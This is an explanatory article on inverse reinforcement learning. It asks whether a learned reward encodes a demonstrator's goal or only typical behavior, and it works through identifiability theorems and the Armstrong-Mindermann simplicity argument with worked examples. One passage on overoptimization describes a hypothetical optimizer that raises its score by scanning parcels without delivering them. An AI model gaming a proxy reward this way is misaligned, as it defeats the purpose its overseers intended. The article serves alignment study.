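# Does a Learned Reward Encode a Goal or Only Typical Behavior?

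## What is the difference between rewarding a goal and rewarding typical behavior?

A reward function assigns a number to states, actions or outcomes. An agent that learns from rewards adjusts its behavior to make the total of those numbers as large as possible. Engineers write some reward functions by hand and learn many others from data, either recordings of people doing a task or people's choices between two attempts at it. A learned reward function may capture what those people were trying to achieve, or it may only score how familiar behavior looks. Competent people mostly do what works, so familiar actions are usually successful too, and the data give little indication of whether the reward function is scoring success or familiarity.

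### States, policies and rewards

A courier drives each morning from a depot to a customer across a river. The courier's *state* is their position on the map and anything else relevant to the next decision. An *action* is a move available in that state, such as a turn at a junction. A *policy*, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. The courier's policy at the first junction is to take Bridge Road about 95% of the time and Mill Lane otherwise. A reward function for the job might give 100 points for delivering a parcel and subtract one point per minute on the road.

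Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that collects a lot of reward. In one of the earliest algorithms that *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes, the agent attempts the task, adds up the reward, then makes the actions from high-scoring attempts more probable and those from low-scoring attempts less probable. Nothing in this procedure refers to how a person would do the task.

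Writing a good reward function is often hard. Gammelli and colleagues warn that optimization can exploit a carelessly chosen one in undesirable ways, and nobody has a formula for qualities such as the helpfulness of an answer. These problems motivate learning from a *demonstrator*, the person or agent whose behavior supplies the data. *Behavior cloning* copies the demonstrator's policy directly, by predicting the action from the state. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) instead looks for a reward function that would make the observed behavior sensible.

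For that, IRL needs an assumption about the *planner*, the process that turns a reward into a policy. A common one is that the demonstrator is *soft-optimal*, which means that the probability of an action rises exponentially with its long-run value Q(s,a):

π(a|s) ∝ exp(Q(s,a)/μ)

The constant μ sets how noisy the choices are. Suppose Bridge Road takes 10 minutes, Mill Lane takes 16, and μ is 2 points. The odds on Bridge Road are then exp(6/2), or about 20 to 1, which gives the 95 mornings in 100. IRL works in reverse and infers the value of the six minutes from the choices made on those mornings. If it makes a wrong assumption about the planner, the value it infers will be wrong. In an essay on such errors, Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who travels to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes this person knew the café was closed will conclude that the person wanted a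 walk.

A *reward model* is a learned reward function, usually a neural network. Developers of language models commonly train theirs on pairwise comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, give the practical reason: people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write a good one. The standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, ties the choice to the difference between the two scores:

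P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

A lead of 3 points means that A wins about 95 times in 100. A dispatcher who compared pairs of delivery logs could train a reward model for couriers in the same way. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to give high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for moving far from a *reference policy*, such as the model before this stage. The penalty is the *KL divergence*, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

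### Two rewards behind the same record

A *goal reward* is a learned reward that scores whether behavior achieves what the demonstrator or judge wants, by whatever means. A *typicality reward* scores how probable or familiar the behavior is relative to some reference behavior. Its simplest form is log π_ref(a|s), the log probability of action a in state s under the reference policy. For the courier, the reference policy might be the driving record of the past year.

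Both rewards fit the driver's choices on ordinary mornings. Under the goal reward, Bridge Road earns 90 points and Mill Lane 84. Under the typicality reward, Bridge Road earns log 0.95, about −0.05, and Mill Lane earns log 0.05, about −3. With μ set to 2 for the goal reward and 1 for the typicality reward, a soft-optimal driver takes Bridge Road about 95 times in 100 under either. Observing more ordinary mornings would not help tell the two rewards apart, because a typicality reward can fit all the data from one unchanging environment.

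The courier got into the habit of taking Bridge Road because it was quick, which is why the two explanations agree. Where their predictions differ, the difference can be tiny. Steinhardt and Evans describe a person who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. A system that concludes the person enjoys boring tasks predicts the behavior correctly 99% of the time. A system that has the right goal but is slightly wrong about how the work leads to it can easily be less accurate.

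*An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models* (2026) uses more than 9,000 routes driven by Amazon's delivery drivers, which deviate systematically from the fastest tours. Decision rules about delivery zones improve predictions of new routes, but the improvement doesn't show whether the rules reflect habit or something that a table of travel times omits, such as where a van can park. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026), a review of research on route and activity choice, makes the general point that matching the paths people take is not the same as recovering their preferences.

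### Three tests that separate them

**One test is to change how actions lead to outcomes.** Suppose the bridge closes for repairs. Taking Bridge Road now means driving to the barrier, turning around and going a long way back, which takes 30 minutes in all. The goal reward gives Bridge Road 70 points and Mill Lane 84, so a delivery robot that maximized it would take the detour. A typicality reward based on mornings when the bridge was open still puts Bridge Road ahead by 3, so a robot that maximized it would drive to the barrier. The test only works if the closure is new. If the record contains earlier closures and the state includes whether the bridge is open, the detour is the typical action on such days.

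Besides a reward, the test requires an explicit model of how actions lead to new states. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that behavior under changed dynamics can't be predicted without one. In the courier's case, the model is a corrected map, which a planner uses to work out a new route. The system in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) is suited to this because it learns a reward for each stretch of road from users' trips, then uses a search algorithm to find the highest-scoring path to any destination. However, its main result measures agreement with what drivers did. The recommended route matched the driven one exactly on about 50% of car trips worldwide, against 43% for a hand-designed score. Evidence from real interventions is scarcer, as Tran and colleagues found across the transport literature. They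 add that even a detour can be misleading evidence of a driver's goal. A driver who avoids a toll road may be saving money, but may also have a school deadline, not know the road, or have lost the GPS signal, and a flexible enough reward can fit any of these explanations.

One way to tell the two rewards apart is to present an unusual success. Suppose the courier puts the parcel on a passenger ferry and the customer has it in eight minutes. A goal reward scores this above any drive. A typicality reward scores it near the bottom, because the record contains nothing like it. *GIFT* (2026), a method for robots, addresses a mild case, in which a robot has learned a reward for packing a paintbrush and then encounters molding clay. The method infers that the person intended to pack art supplies, treats the clay as equivalent to the paintbrush, and applies the old reward unchanged. The reward transfers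 to the clay only through the inferred intent, which suggests that the reward alone was tied to the paintbrush.

Someone has to establish separately that the unusual case is a success. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) notes in its survey of earlier work that human writing is not the most predictable text for a language model, so being hard to predict is not in itself a defect. The survey also reports that text sampled to be improbable is often bad, so a reward that gives strange text low scores may be right about most of it.

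The two rewards differ when a failure looks like typical behavior. For example, the courier may follow the usual route at the usual hour but leave the parcel at the wrong house. The total typicality score stays high because nearly every step is typical, but the courier does not earn the goal reward's 100 points.

*Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (Roy, Bhatia and Eger, 2026) compares pictures that match a prompt but show an unusual subject with pictures that show a typical subject but get part of the prompt wrong. One prompt asks for an animal beside a pond, with a single small branch behind it. The correct picture shows a cockroach and one branch, while the other shows a cat, a far more typical animal, and gets the branch wrong. Across 900 such pairs, the majority of human annotators chose the correct picture in 82% to 91% of cases, depending on the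 subject matter. Two reward models trained on human preferences between images did worse. PickScore ranked the correct picture higher in only 31% to 34% of cases, and ImageReward did so in 48% to 62%.

A model that ignored both the branch and the animal would score near 50%, so PickScore's much lower score suggests that it favors the typical picture. ImageReward's scores could reflect a weaker preference of the same kind, but insensitivity to details like the branch would explain them about as well. Roy and colleagues also trained their own scorer on pairs of this kind, and it reached 91% to 98%. But the correct picture in these pairs is always the less typical one by design, so a scorer could do well by learning to favor unusual animals. A fair test would also include typical pictures that are correct and unusual ones that are wrong.

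### Mixtures, and conformity as a goal

Most learned rewards lie somewhere between the two ends. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, write the mixture as an equation for the reward of an answer y to a prompt x:

r(x,y) = r_true(x,y) + α log π_ref(y|x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is the answer's real usefulness, π_ref is a language model before any training on preferences, ε is noise, and α is the weight on typicality. The estimate of α comes from 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had marked as equally correct. Within these pairs, the more predictable answer tended to get the higher mark for overall helpfulness. The estimate was 0.57 ± 0.07 when one base model was used to measure predictability and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another. Some of this preference may be legitimate, because equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear prose, which readers are right to value,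 tends to be predictable. The estimate shows that the raters' marks rise with typicality, but not how much of the rise is a mistake.

Trained reward models show a similar pattern. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), all ten reward models gave higher scores to more common words when the prompt asked for the best of something. Seven of the ten also did so when the prompt asked for the worst, which a bias toward pleasant words is unlikely to explain.

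In some tasks, though, the goal is to conform, as when a guest follows local table manners or a copy editor applies the house style. Driving is partly like this, because other drivers rely on a car to behave as cars there usually do. Sun and van der Schaar give the example of ALVINN, a self-driving system of the late 1980s whose training objective was to mimic human driving. In such cases, giving typical behavior a high score is not an error, as long as the reference behavior comes from the right people.

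Even then, the closed bridge is a problem. Local drivers who learn of the closure will change their route, so a robot that keeps imitating last year's traffic no longer conforms to what anyone does. To conform to what people would do now, the robot needs some understanding of why they chose their earlier routes.

Either kind of reward could predict the courier's next ordinary morning. The difference matters because rewards are meant to be optimized, and optimization leads to behavior that the data did not contain. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use *distribution shift*. Plain copying already suffers from it, because one mistake puts the copier in a state the demonstrator never visited, where further mistakes are more likely. In the analysis that Sun and van der Schaar review, the bound on expected mistakes grows with the square of the number of steps. Optimization adds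 to the shift by favoring behavior that scores higher, even when it is far from the data. With a sound goal reward, the optimizer may find the ferry. If the reward counts scanned parcels instead of received ones, it may scan parcels without delivering them. This is *overoptimization*, in which raising the score worsens what the score was meant to measure. With a typicality reward learned from last year's record, the optimizer goes to the barrier every morning and still scores high.

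## Can watching behavior tell the two kinds of reward apart?

The courier's ordinary mornings fit both kinds of reward, and a 2021 theorem shows that the same is true of behavior in any unchanging environment. For any soft-optimal demonstrator, the log probability of the demonstrator's actions is a reward that explains those actions perfectly. Observations from a second, suitably different environment can distinguish the two kinds if the demonstrator wants the same things in both environments and the learner has the right model of how the demonstrator chooses. Researchers use the term *identifiability* for the question of whether unlimited data of a given kind would determine the true reward, and which differences between rewards it would leave unresolved.

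### Why one environment is not enough

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterizes all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal. A constant reward is always among them. If every action in every state gives one point, every policy gets the same total, so every policy is optimal, including the demonstrator's. Martin calls this the degenerate solution in university lecture notes on the method.

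Ruling out constant rewards doesn't help much. A reward that gives one point for the demonstrator's usual action and zero for any other also makes the demonstrator's policy optimal, and it is a crude typicality reward. Ng and Russell chose among such rewards by picking the one that most sharply separates the demonstrator's policy from the alternatives. The learner's designer supplies that rule, and the demonstrations don't favor it over any other.

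A soft-optimal demonstrator reveals more than a perfect one, because the frequency of a second-best action shows how much worse it is. If every state offers the same set of actions, a soft-optimal agent with a constant reward would choose evenly among them, so an uneven split rules the constant reward out. But many other rewards remain. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which ones. Their Theorem 1 assumes finitely many states and actions, and a learner that knows how actions lead to new states, the demonstrator's exact policy π, and the noise constant, here written λ instead of μ. It also assumes a known discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, by which the demonstrator multiplies rewards for each step of delay. Every reward that makes π soft-optimal then has the form

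f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s')]

Here s' is the next state, E is the average over the states that action a may lead to from s, and v is any function that assigns a number to each state.

The derivation is short. In this setting a soft-optimal agent maximizes its total reward plus a bonus, weighted by λ, for keeping its choices random. Let V(s) be the long-run value of a state, bonus included, and let Q(s,a) = f(s,a) + γ E[V(s')] be the value of an action. The agent then chooses with probability π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ). Taking logarithms and substituting for Q gives

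λ log π(a|s) = f(s,a) + γ E[V(s')] − V(s)

Rearranging this gives the formula in the theorem, with v equal to the reward's own value function, so every reward that fits has the stated form. For the converse, suppose we pick any v and define f by the formula. The value of each action is then λ log π(a|s) + v(s). Because the action probabilities in each state sum to 1, the value of the state is v(s). Cao and colleagues prove that no other value function satisfies the equations when γ is below 1, so the soft-optimal policy for f is π.

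When v is zero everywhere, the reward becomes f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s), the pure typicality reward with the demonstrator as the reference policy. Every state has value zero under this reward, so the agent picks each action only for its immediate reward. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) calls this the "myopic reward" and proves that a standard form of IRL, when it searches only among rewards of this type, gives the same answer as fitting a policy to the data by maximum likelihood, which is behavior cloning.

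The equation also explains why typicality works so well in the environment where the demonstrations were collected. Its left side is the typicality reward, and its right side is Q(s,a) − V(s), the *advantage* of an action, or how much better the action is than the agent's usual value in that state. A soft-optimal demonstrator is therefore more likely to take better actions, and the log probability of an action equals its advantage. But that advantage includes the value of the states the action led to in the original environment, even if the action leads elsewhere in a new one.

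With n states and k actions, a reward consists of n × k numbers. A policy supplies only n × (k − 1), because the probabilities in each state must sum to 1. That leaves one free number per state, which is v. Cao and colleagues demonstrated this on a random problem with 10 states and 5 actions, where 40 known quantities have to determine 50 unknown ones. They gave the learner the exact policy and dynamics and started it from six random points. The learned reward reproduced the demonstrator's probabilities with errors on the order of 0.0001, but it was not the true reward. More data would not have helped, because the learner already had perfect information.

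### Two rooms

In a smaller example, a demonstrator stands at a fork where the left corridor leads to room A and the right corridor to room B. After reaching a room, it leaves. Leaving A gives a reward of ln 9, or 2.197, and every other action gives zero. Let λ and γ both be 1. (The game ends after two steps, and Cao and colleagues give a version of the theorem for such cases that fixes the value at the end, here zero.) The value of going left is 2.197 higher than that of going right, so the odds of going left are e^2.197, or 9 to 1, and the demonstrator goes left with probability 0.9.

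The typicality reward is ln 0.9 for going left, ln 0.1 for going right, and zero for leaving either room. It produces the same policy. Then a builder swaps the corridors, so left leads to B and right to A.

| | Goal reward | Typicality reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for going left | 0 | −0.105 |
| Pay for going right | 0 | −2.303 |
| Pay for leaving A | 2.197 | 0 |
| Pay for leaving B | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of left, original corridors | 90% | 90% |
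| Probability of left, swapped corridors | 10% | 90% |
| Probability of reaching A, swapped corridors | 90% | 10% |

With the goal reward, the agent now goes right nine times in ten, so it still reaches A 90% of the time. With the typicality reward, it keeps going left, and its arrivals at A fall from 90% to 10%. Harder optimization widens the difference. In the original building, an agent that maximized either reward would always go left and so reach A more often than the demonstrator did. After the swap, an agent that maximized the goal reward would always reach A, while one that maximized the typicality reward never would.

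The two rewards differ by *potential shaping*, which moves reward between earlier and later steps by adding γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s'. The potential Φ assigns each state a number. If Φ is the value of each state under the goal reward (2.303 at the fork, 2.197 in A and 0 in B), the shaped reward is 0 + 2.197 − 2.303 = −0.105 for going left, 0 + 0 − 2.303 = −2.303 for going right, and 2.197 − 2.197 = 0 for leaving A. These are the entries in the typicality column, where the reward for leaving A has moved to the earlier choice of corridor.

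This doesn't contradict the proof in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues, 2022) that shaping never changes a soft-optimal agent's policy, whatever the dynamics. Shaping is harmless in every environment if the reward depends on where the agent actually arrives. Suppose the agent earned −0.105 for arriving in A from the fork. After the swap, it would earn −0.105 for going right and −2.303 for going left, so it would go right 90% of the time. But a typicality reward of the form log π(a|s) depends on the action taken in a state, not on where it leads. It still gives "left" −0.105 after the swap, even though left no longer leads to A.

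### What a second environment adds

The learner now watches the same demonstrator walk through the swapped building. Let c be the extra reward for taking the left corridor over the right one, and d the extra reward for leaving by A over leaving by B. The log odds of going left are c + d in the original building and c − d after the swap, since left now leads to B.

If the demonstrator goes left 90% of the time at first and 10% after the swap, then c + d = 2.197 and c − d = −2.197. This gives c = 0 and d = 2.197, so the demonstrator cares about the rooms and not the corridors. If the demonstrator still goes left 90% of the time after the swap, then c = 2.197 and d = 0, which is the typicality reward. An even split after the swap would give c = d = 1.099, an equal mixture of the two. The method measures how much of a preference is for the action and how much is for its result. It can't show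 whether a demonstrator with a large c has a habit of going left or enjoys the view from that corridor.

Changing the demonstrator's discount factor distinguishes the two rewards as well as changing the floor plan does. With a discount factor of 0.5, the log odds of going left in the original building are c + d/2. A demonstrator with the goal reward would go left only 75% of the time, because the reward comes a step later and now counts for half. With the typicality reward, which comes immediately, the demonstrator would still go left 90% of the time.

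Cao and colleagues prove the general result. Suppose the learner observes two soft-optimal agents with the same reward but different discount factors or different dynamics. Then either no single reward fits both, or the reward is unique up to an added constant. The theorem requires the two environments to be *value-distinguishing*. Formally, suppose that two functions w and w̃, each giving every state a number, satisfy

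w(s) − γ E[w(s')] = w̃(s) − γ̃ Ẽ[w̃(s')]

for every state and action, where the tilde marks the second environment. The environments are value-distinguishing if this can happen only when w or w̃ is constant. Each side of the equation is a shaping that leaves no trace in one of the environments, so the condition means that no shaping, apart from a constant, escapes notice in both. There is one equation for every pair of state and action but only two unknowns per state, so the condition tends to hold when different actions have sufficiently varied effects.

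In the two-room game, behavior leaves the reward slightly more ambiguous than the theorem allows. Every run uses one corridor and leaves one room, so adding a point to both corridors, or to both rooms, doesn't change the agent's choices. These additions would matter only if the agent could decide how many steps to take.

In the random problem with 10 states, Cao and colleagues added a second policy from a demonstrator with a discount factor of 0.25, compared with 0.95 for the first. From the same six starting points, the learner now recovered the true reward up to a constant each time, with errors about a tenth as large as before.

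The demonstrators' patience needs to differ by a large amount, as it does here, because a small difference is hard to detect. In the two-room game, a second demonstrator with a discount factor of 0.99 would go left 89.8% of the time instead of 90%. That gap would reach twice its standard error only after about 180,000 observed choices from each demonstrator. With a discount factor of 0.5, about 50 would be enough. Cao and colleagues make the same point using linear algebra, noting that two environments can satisfy the theorem's conditions and still give a system of equations so close to singular that small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward.

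A known deadline can replace the second environment. With one step left, an agent has no later choices to consider, so its behavior reflects only the immediate reward and any known final reward. With many steps left, the same agent in the same state also weighs the future. Comparing early and late behavior is therefore like comparing behavior under different discount factors. Cao and colleagues show that this recovers the reward up to a constant if the reward doesn't change over time, the agent can reach every state in the same number of steps, and different action sequences spread its time differently enough across the states. In one of their examples, the agent can move from A to B or C, from B to A, and from C to B. Some loops take two steps and others three, and a horizon of seven steps is enough. If every loop took an even number of steps, reward could be shifted between even and odd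 steps without changing behavior.

### Carrying a reward into new dynamics

Whether the ambiguity matters depends on how the reward will be used. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) catalogs the ambiguity left by different kinds of data and compares it with the ambiguity that different uses can tolerate. The paper allows the reward to depend on the next state as well as on the current state and action, which adds an ambiguity it calls S'-redistribution. If an action leads to X or Y with equal probability, a reward of 1 in each case has the same average as a reward of 100 for X and −98 for Y, so behavior can't distinguish the two. Rewards for transitions that never happen can take any value.

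| What the learner observes, without limit | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|
| The policy of a perfectly optimal demonstrator | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| The policy of a soft-optimal demonstrator | Potential shaping and S'-redistribution |
| Recorded runs of a soft-optimal demonstrator | The same, plus all rewards for transitions that no run can reach |
| Recorded runs of a perfectly optimal demonstrator | Almost anything in unvisited states, as long as going there doesn't become attractive |

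None of this is a problem if the reward is used only to compute an optimal policy for the same environment, because every reward that fits a soft-optimal policy leads to the same optimal actions there. It can become a problem when the dynamics change. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the new dynamics differ from the old, one can choose any expected payoff for each action and some reward that fits the data perfectly will produce those payoffs. In the two-room game, the learner never saw anyone turn left and end up in B, so it may assign that event any score. The theorem shows that such rewards exist, but which one a learner picks depends on its built-in biases, such as a preference for simple rewards.

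Robert Lucas raised this problem in economics in 1976, in a critique that Cao and colleagues cite. He warned that models built from people's decision rules fail when government policy changes, because people then change their rules. To predict what they will do, an analyst needs to know the rewards behind the rules.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked how precisely one must know those rewards. Their rewards depend only on state and action, which rules out S'-redistribution but not shaping. They count IRL as generalizing if, under every nearby version of the dynamics and any setting of the safety limits, all the rewards that fit the demonstrations lead to the same behavior. This happens if and only if the data determine the true reward up to a constant. In the proof, they find two sets of dynamics,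 arbitrarily close to the original, such that only the true reward and its constant shifts give the right behavior in both. So a learner that considers every possible reward, and sees only one environment with more than one state, never meets the standard.

The theorem's standard is strict because it requires exactly the same behavior. Suppose the builder adds a crossing that sends the agent to the wrong room 5% of the time, instead of swapping the corridors. The agent would go left 88% of the time with the goal reward and 90% with the typicality reward. The theorem counts this as different behavior, though few users would care. It shows that identical behavior can't be guaranteed for all nearby dynamics, but the size of the difference depends on how far the dynamics move.

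Restricting the rewards that the learner may consider can replace a second environment. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that one environment is enough if the reward is a weighted sum of known features and no combination of these features can reproduce shaping or the penalties for breaking a safety limit. When the dynamics are known, one can check this condition by calculating the rank of a matrix. Cao and colleagues give a similar result for rewards that depend only on the state, a restriction that some algorithms for learning transferable rewards build in. In the two-room game, a state-only reward must be the same for both corridors, so c is 0 and the original building alone gives d = 2.197.

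But the learner then relies on the restriction instead of evidence from the second environment. A demonstrator who goes left for the sake of the corridor would produce the same record, and the learner would attribute the whole preference to room A. Larger problems offer some protection, because requiring the reward to ignore actions imposes many more equations than there are unknowns. A demonstrator who cares about actions will therefore often leave a record that no state-only reward can fit.

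The ambiguity also arises beyond small tables of states and actions. The 2026 paper by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extends the theory to very general spaces, including continuous ones such as a robot's joint angles and motor torques. For bounded rewards, a fixed number of steps and a soft-optimal demonstrator, two rewards produce the same distribution of behavior exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and changes that matter only in situations of probability zero.

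The paper also shows that, for rewards that are weighted sums of features, the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. However, this error measure doesn't count differences in the weights that behavior cannot reveal. A thousand more runs through the original building would improve the estimate of c + d but not of c − d.

### What the theorems assume about the demonstrator

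Exact recovery depends on the demonstrator being soft-optimal. A perfectly optimal demonstrator would always go left in the original building and always right after the swap, so the learner could conclude only that d is larger than the size of c. That is still enough to reject the pure typicality reward, for which d is 0. Skalse and colleagues also cover Boltzmann-rational demonstrators, who choose by the same exponential rule but plan as if their later choices will be perfect. These demonstrators' behavior also leaves shaping undetermined. The typicality reward that fits such a demonstrator scores each action by its log probability minus that of the most likely action in that state.

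Other departures from the model leave more room for error. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour consider an agent with two actions worth 0 and 2 points, and a rule that it may take the better one at most three quarters of the time. The agent takes it exactly that often. A learner that doesn't know about the rule sees odds of 3 to 1 and infers a difference of ln 3, or about 1.10 points, instead of 2. A learner that knows the rule can infer only that the difference is at least 1.10, because an agent with a much stronger preference would stop at the same limit.

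Another difficulty is that the theorems assume each step of delay shrinks a reward by the same factor. Behavioral research suggests that *hyperbolic* discounting describes people better, with a weight such as 1/(1+t) for a reward t steps away. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefits that follow are worth 30. At the time of purchase, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person buys the membership. Once they reach the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home. A learner that assumed a constant discount factor would have to explain the purchase some other way, for example by inferring that the person likes owning memberships. Skalse and Abate prove that for such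 demonstrators, IRL generally can't infer enough about the reward to identify the correct optimal policy. The problem is even harder when the learner doesn't know the demonstrator's biases.

Recovery from several environments also requires the reward to be the same in all of them. Suppose the learner watches one person in the original building and another after the swap. The first wants to reach A and goes left 90% of the time. The second wants to reach B just as much and, since left now leads to B, also goes left 90% of the time. A learner that assumes they share a reward solves the two equations and finds c = 2.197 and d = 0. It wrongly concludes that neither person cares which room they reach, when that is all either of them cares about. The same error occurs with a single demonstrator who hasn't heard about the swap and goes left expecting to find A, like the person who walked to the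 closed café.

The two-room equations can't expose these mistakes, because two unknowns can always be chosen to fit two observations. Adding a third environment, where both corridors lead to A, can expose them. The mistaken reward predicts that the first person would still go left 90% of the time there, whereas someone who cares only about the rooms would choose evenly.

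## Does preferring the simplest explanation reveal the true goal?

Watching a demonstrator in several environments can reveal the demonstrator's goal if the learner has the right planner. A learner that doesn't know the planner has to infer it together with the reward, and many planner-reward pairs fit the same behavior. When several theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed that the rule fails here because a reward that only encodes typical behavior is always close to the simplest explanation of what a person does, and the exact opposite of the person's goal is about as simple as the goal itself.

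### Two unknowns behind every action

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner covers everything that stands between wanting and doing, such as biases, false beliefs and limited foresight. Applied to the reward, it gives the person's policy:

π = p(R)

To keep the mathematics simple, they assume that the person always takes the same action in a given state. They also assume that the learner knows π completely, so it has nothing more to learn from observation. The learner then only has to split π into p and R.

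Suppose the courier drives up to the barrier on the first morning of the bridge repairs. The courier may have wanted to deliver the parcel quickly but not heard about the closure, or may have heard about it and wanted to watch the repairs. Each explanation combines a different planner with a different reward, and both predict the drive to the barrier.

Without assumptions about the planner, every reward R fits the policy π, because an *indifferent planner* ignores R and outputs π. This planner appears in the first of three "degenerate" explanations, which fit any behavior.

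| Planner | Reward | What an agent maximizing this reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: follows π whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Anything |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | R_π: 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Copy the person |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −R_π: −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Anything except what the person does |

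R_π, the crude typicality reward from the previous section, is the most basic reward of that kind. It gives at most one point per step, and the person earns that point every time, so everything the person does counts as correct, including driving to the barrier.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, written K, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. Their argument has two steps. First, anyone who has a planner and a reward that fit can compute the policy by running one on the other. This adds only a short instruction, of length a:

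K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a

Second, anyone who has the policy can construct R_π by checking whether an action matches it. This adds another short instruction, of length b:

K(greedy, R_π) ≤ K(π) + b

The two inequalities imply that the typicality explanation is at most a + b bits longer than any other explanation, including the true one. If the true explanation took a million bits and the two instructions together took 200, the typicality explanation would take at most 1,000,200. The other two degenerate explanations have similar limits.

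The typicality explanation may also be much shorter than the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, and they support this with qualitative arguments. An explanation that people would recognize as correct has to specify how large each mistake is, and the policy alone doesn't contain that information. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they were willing to pay for goods. What each person would have paid without that influence can't be inferred from the offers. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes. In the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, they give different answers about what is rational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. Anyone who divides behavior into goals and mistakes therefore adds information of their own, which makes the explanation longer.

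The argument for the reversed goal needs no conjecture. If −p is the planner that does with any reward what p would do with its negative, then −p applied to −R gives p(R), which is π again. The reversed pair's description adds only two minus signs. Even a few extra bits can matter, because under the usual simplicity prior each one halves an explanation's probability, so ten bits would favor the shorter explanation by about 1,000 to 1. But which pair is shorter depends on the programming language, and the reversed pair could be shorter in a language built around minimizing penalties.

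Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. A measure that penalizes only complicated rewards favors the zero reward, and one that penalizes only complicated planners favors the greedy planner. Counting running time doesn't exclude the indifferent planner, which runs about as fast as the policy. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that one could use the indifferent planner in some states and R_π in the rest, in whatever proportion satisfies the requirement.

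A possible objection is that the same argument would imply that simplicity can't reveal the laws of physics. Physicists also explain one record, the history of the universe, by two unknowns, its laws and its starting conditions. One could invent a "law" that ignores the starting conditions and outputs the whole history. But the shortest program for that output would probably still contain the real laws, and a reader could find them in it. Similarly, the shortest program for a person's behavior might contain the person's goal, even if its official reward is R_π.

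Armstrong and Mindermann consider looking inside the program, using the example of a poker player who holds a full house. Her opponent, Bob, has been betting as if he had something better, and she calls. If she wants the money, she may have judged from the cards that she would probably win. If she wants Bob to win, to flatter him, she may have judged from his confidence that she would probably lose. The two goals are opposites, but an observer could tell them apart by whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. To do this, the observer would have to know which signals in her brain represent cards and which represent Bob. The shortest program for human behavior also may not have separate parts for goals and mistakes.

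The reversed goal matters because an agent that optimized −R when R was the true reward would earn the lowest possible total. An agent's *regret* is the best total it could have achieved under the true reward minus the total it did achieve. Suppose the possible totals under R run from −10 to 10, and an agent's policy earns s. Its regret is 10 − s if R is the true reward and 10 + s if −R is. These add up to 20, so at least one of them is 10 or more. The general result, which Armstrong and Mindermann take from a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, is that for every policy there is some reward under which its regret is at least half the worst possible. That is a worst case, and a learner with good reason to favor R over −R by 1,000 to 1 could expect much less regret, but the reason can't come from the behavior, which fits both equally well.

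### Why more environments don't help

In the two-room game, swapping the corridors showed that the demonstrator cared about room A and not about the left corridor. That conclusion assumed that c, the extra reward for the left corridor, was the same in both buildings. If the reward may depend on the building, c can be 2.197 before the swap and −2.197 after it, with d, the extra reward for leaving by A, equal to 0. The demonstrator would then have liked the left corridor before the swap and the right corridor afterward. Each further floor plan would add one equation and one new unknown.

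If the description of a state includes the environment, R_π can also fit the person's behavior in any number of environments by assigning a reward of 1 to whatever the person does in each one. The theorems that recover a reward from several environments avoid this by assuming that the reward stays fixed while the dynamics change.

A fixed reward still doesn't exclude the reversed goal. A demonstrator who hated room A and always chose what was worst by their own standards would go to A in every building. The recovery theorems also exclude this possibility, by assuming that the demonstrator is soft-optimal and therefore more likely to take better actions. Few people would object to that assumption, but no amount of observation could confirm it.

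### Doing better than the demonstrator

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion informally. In his "easy goal inference problem", the learner has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and it must find a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano considers even this version wide open.

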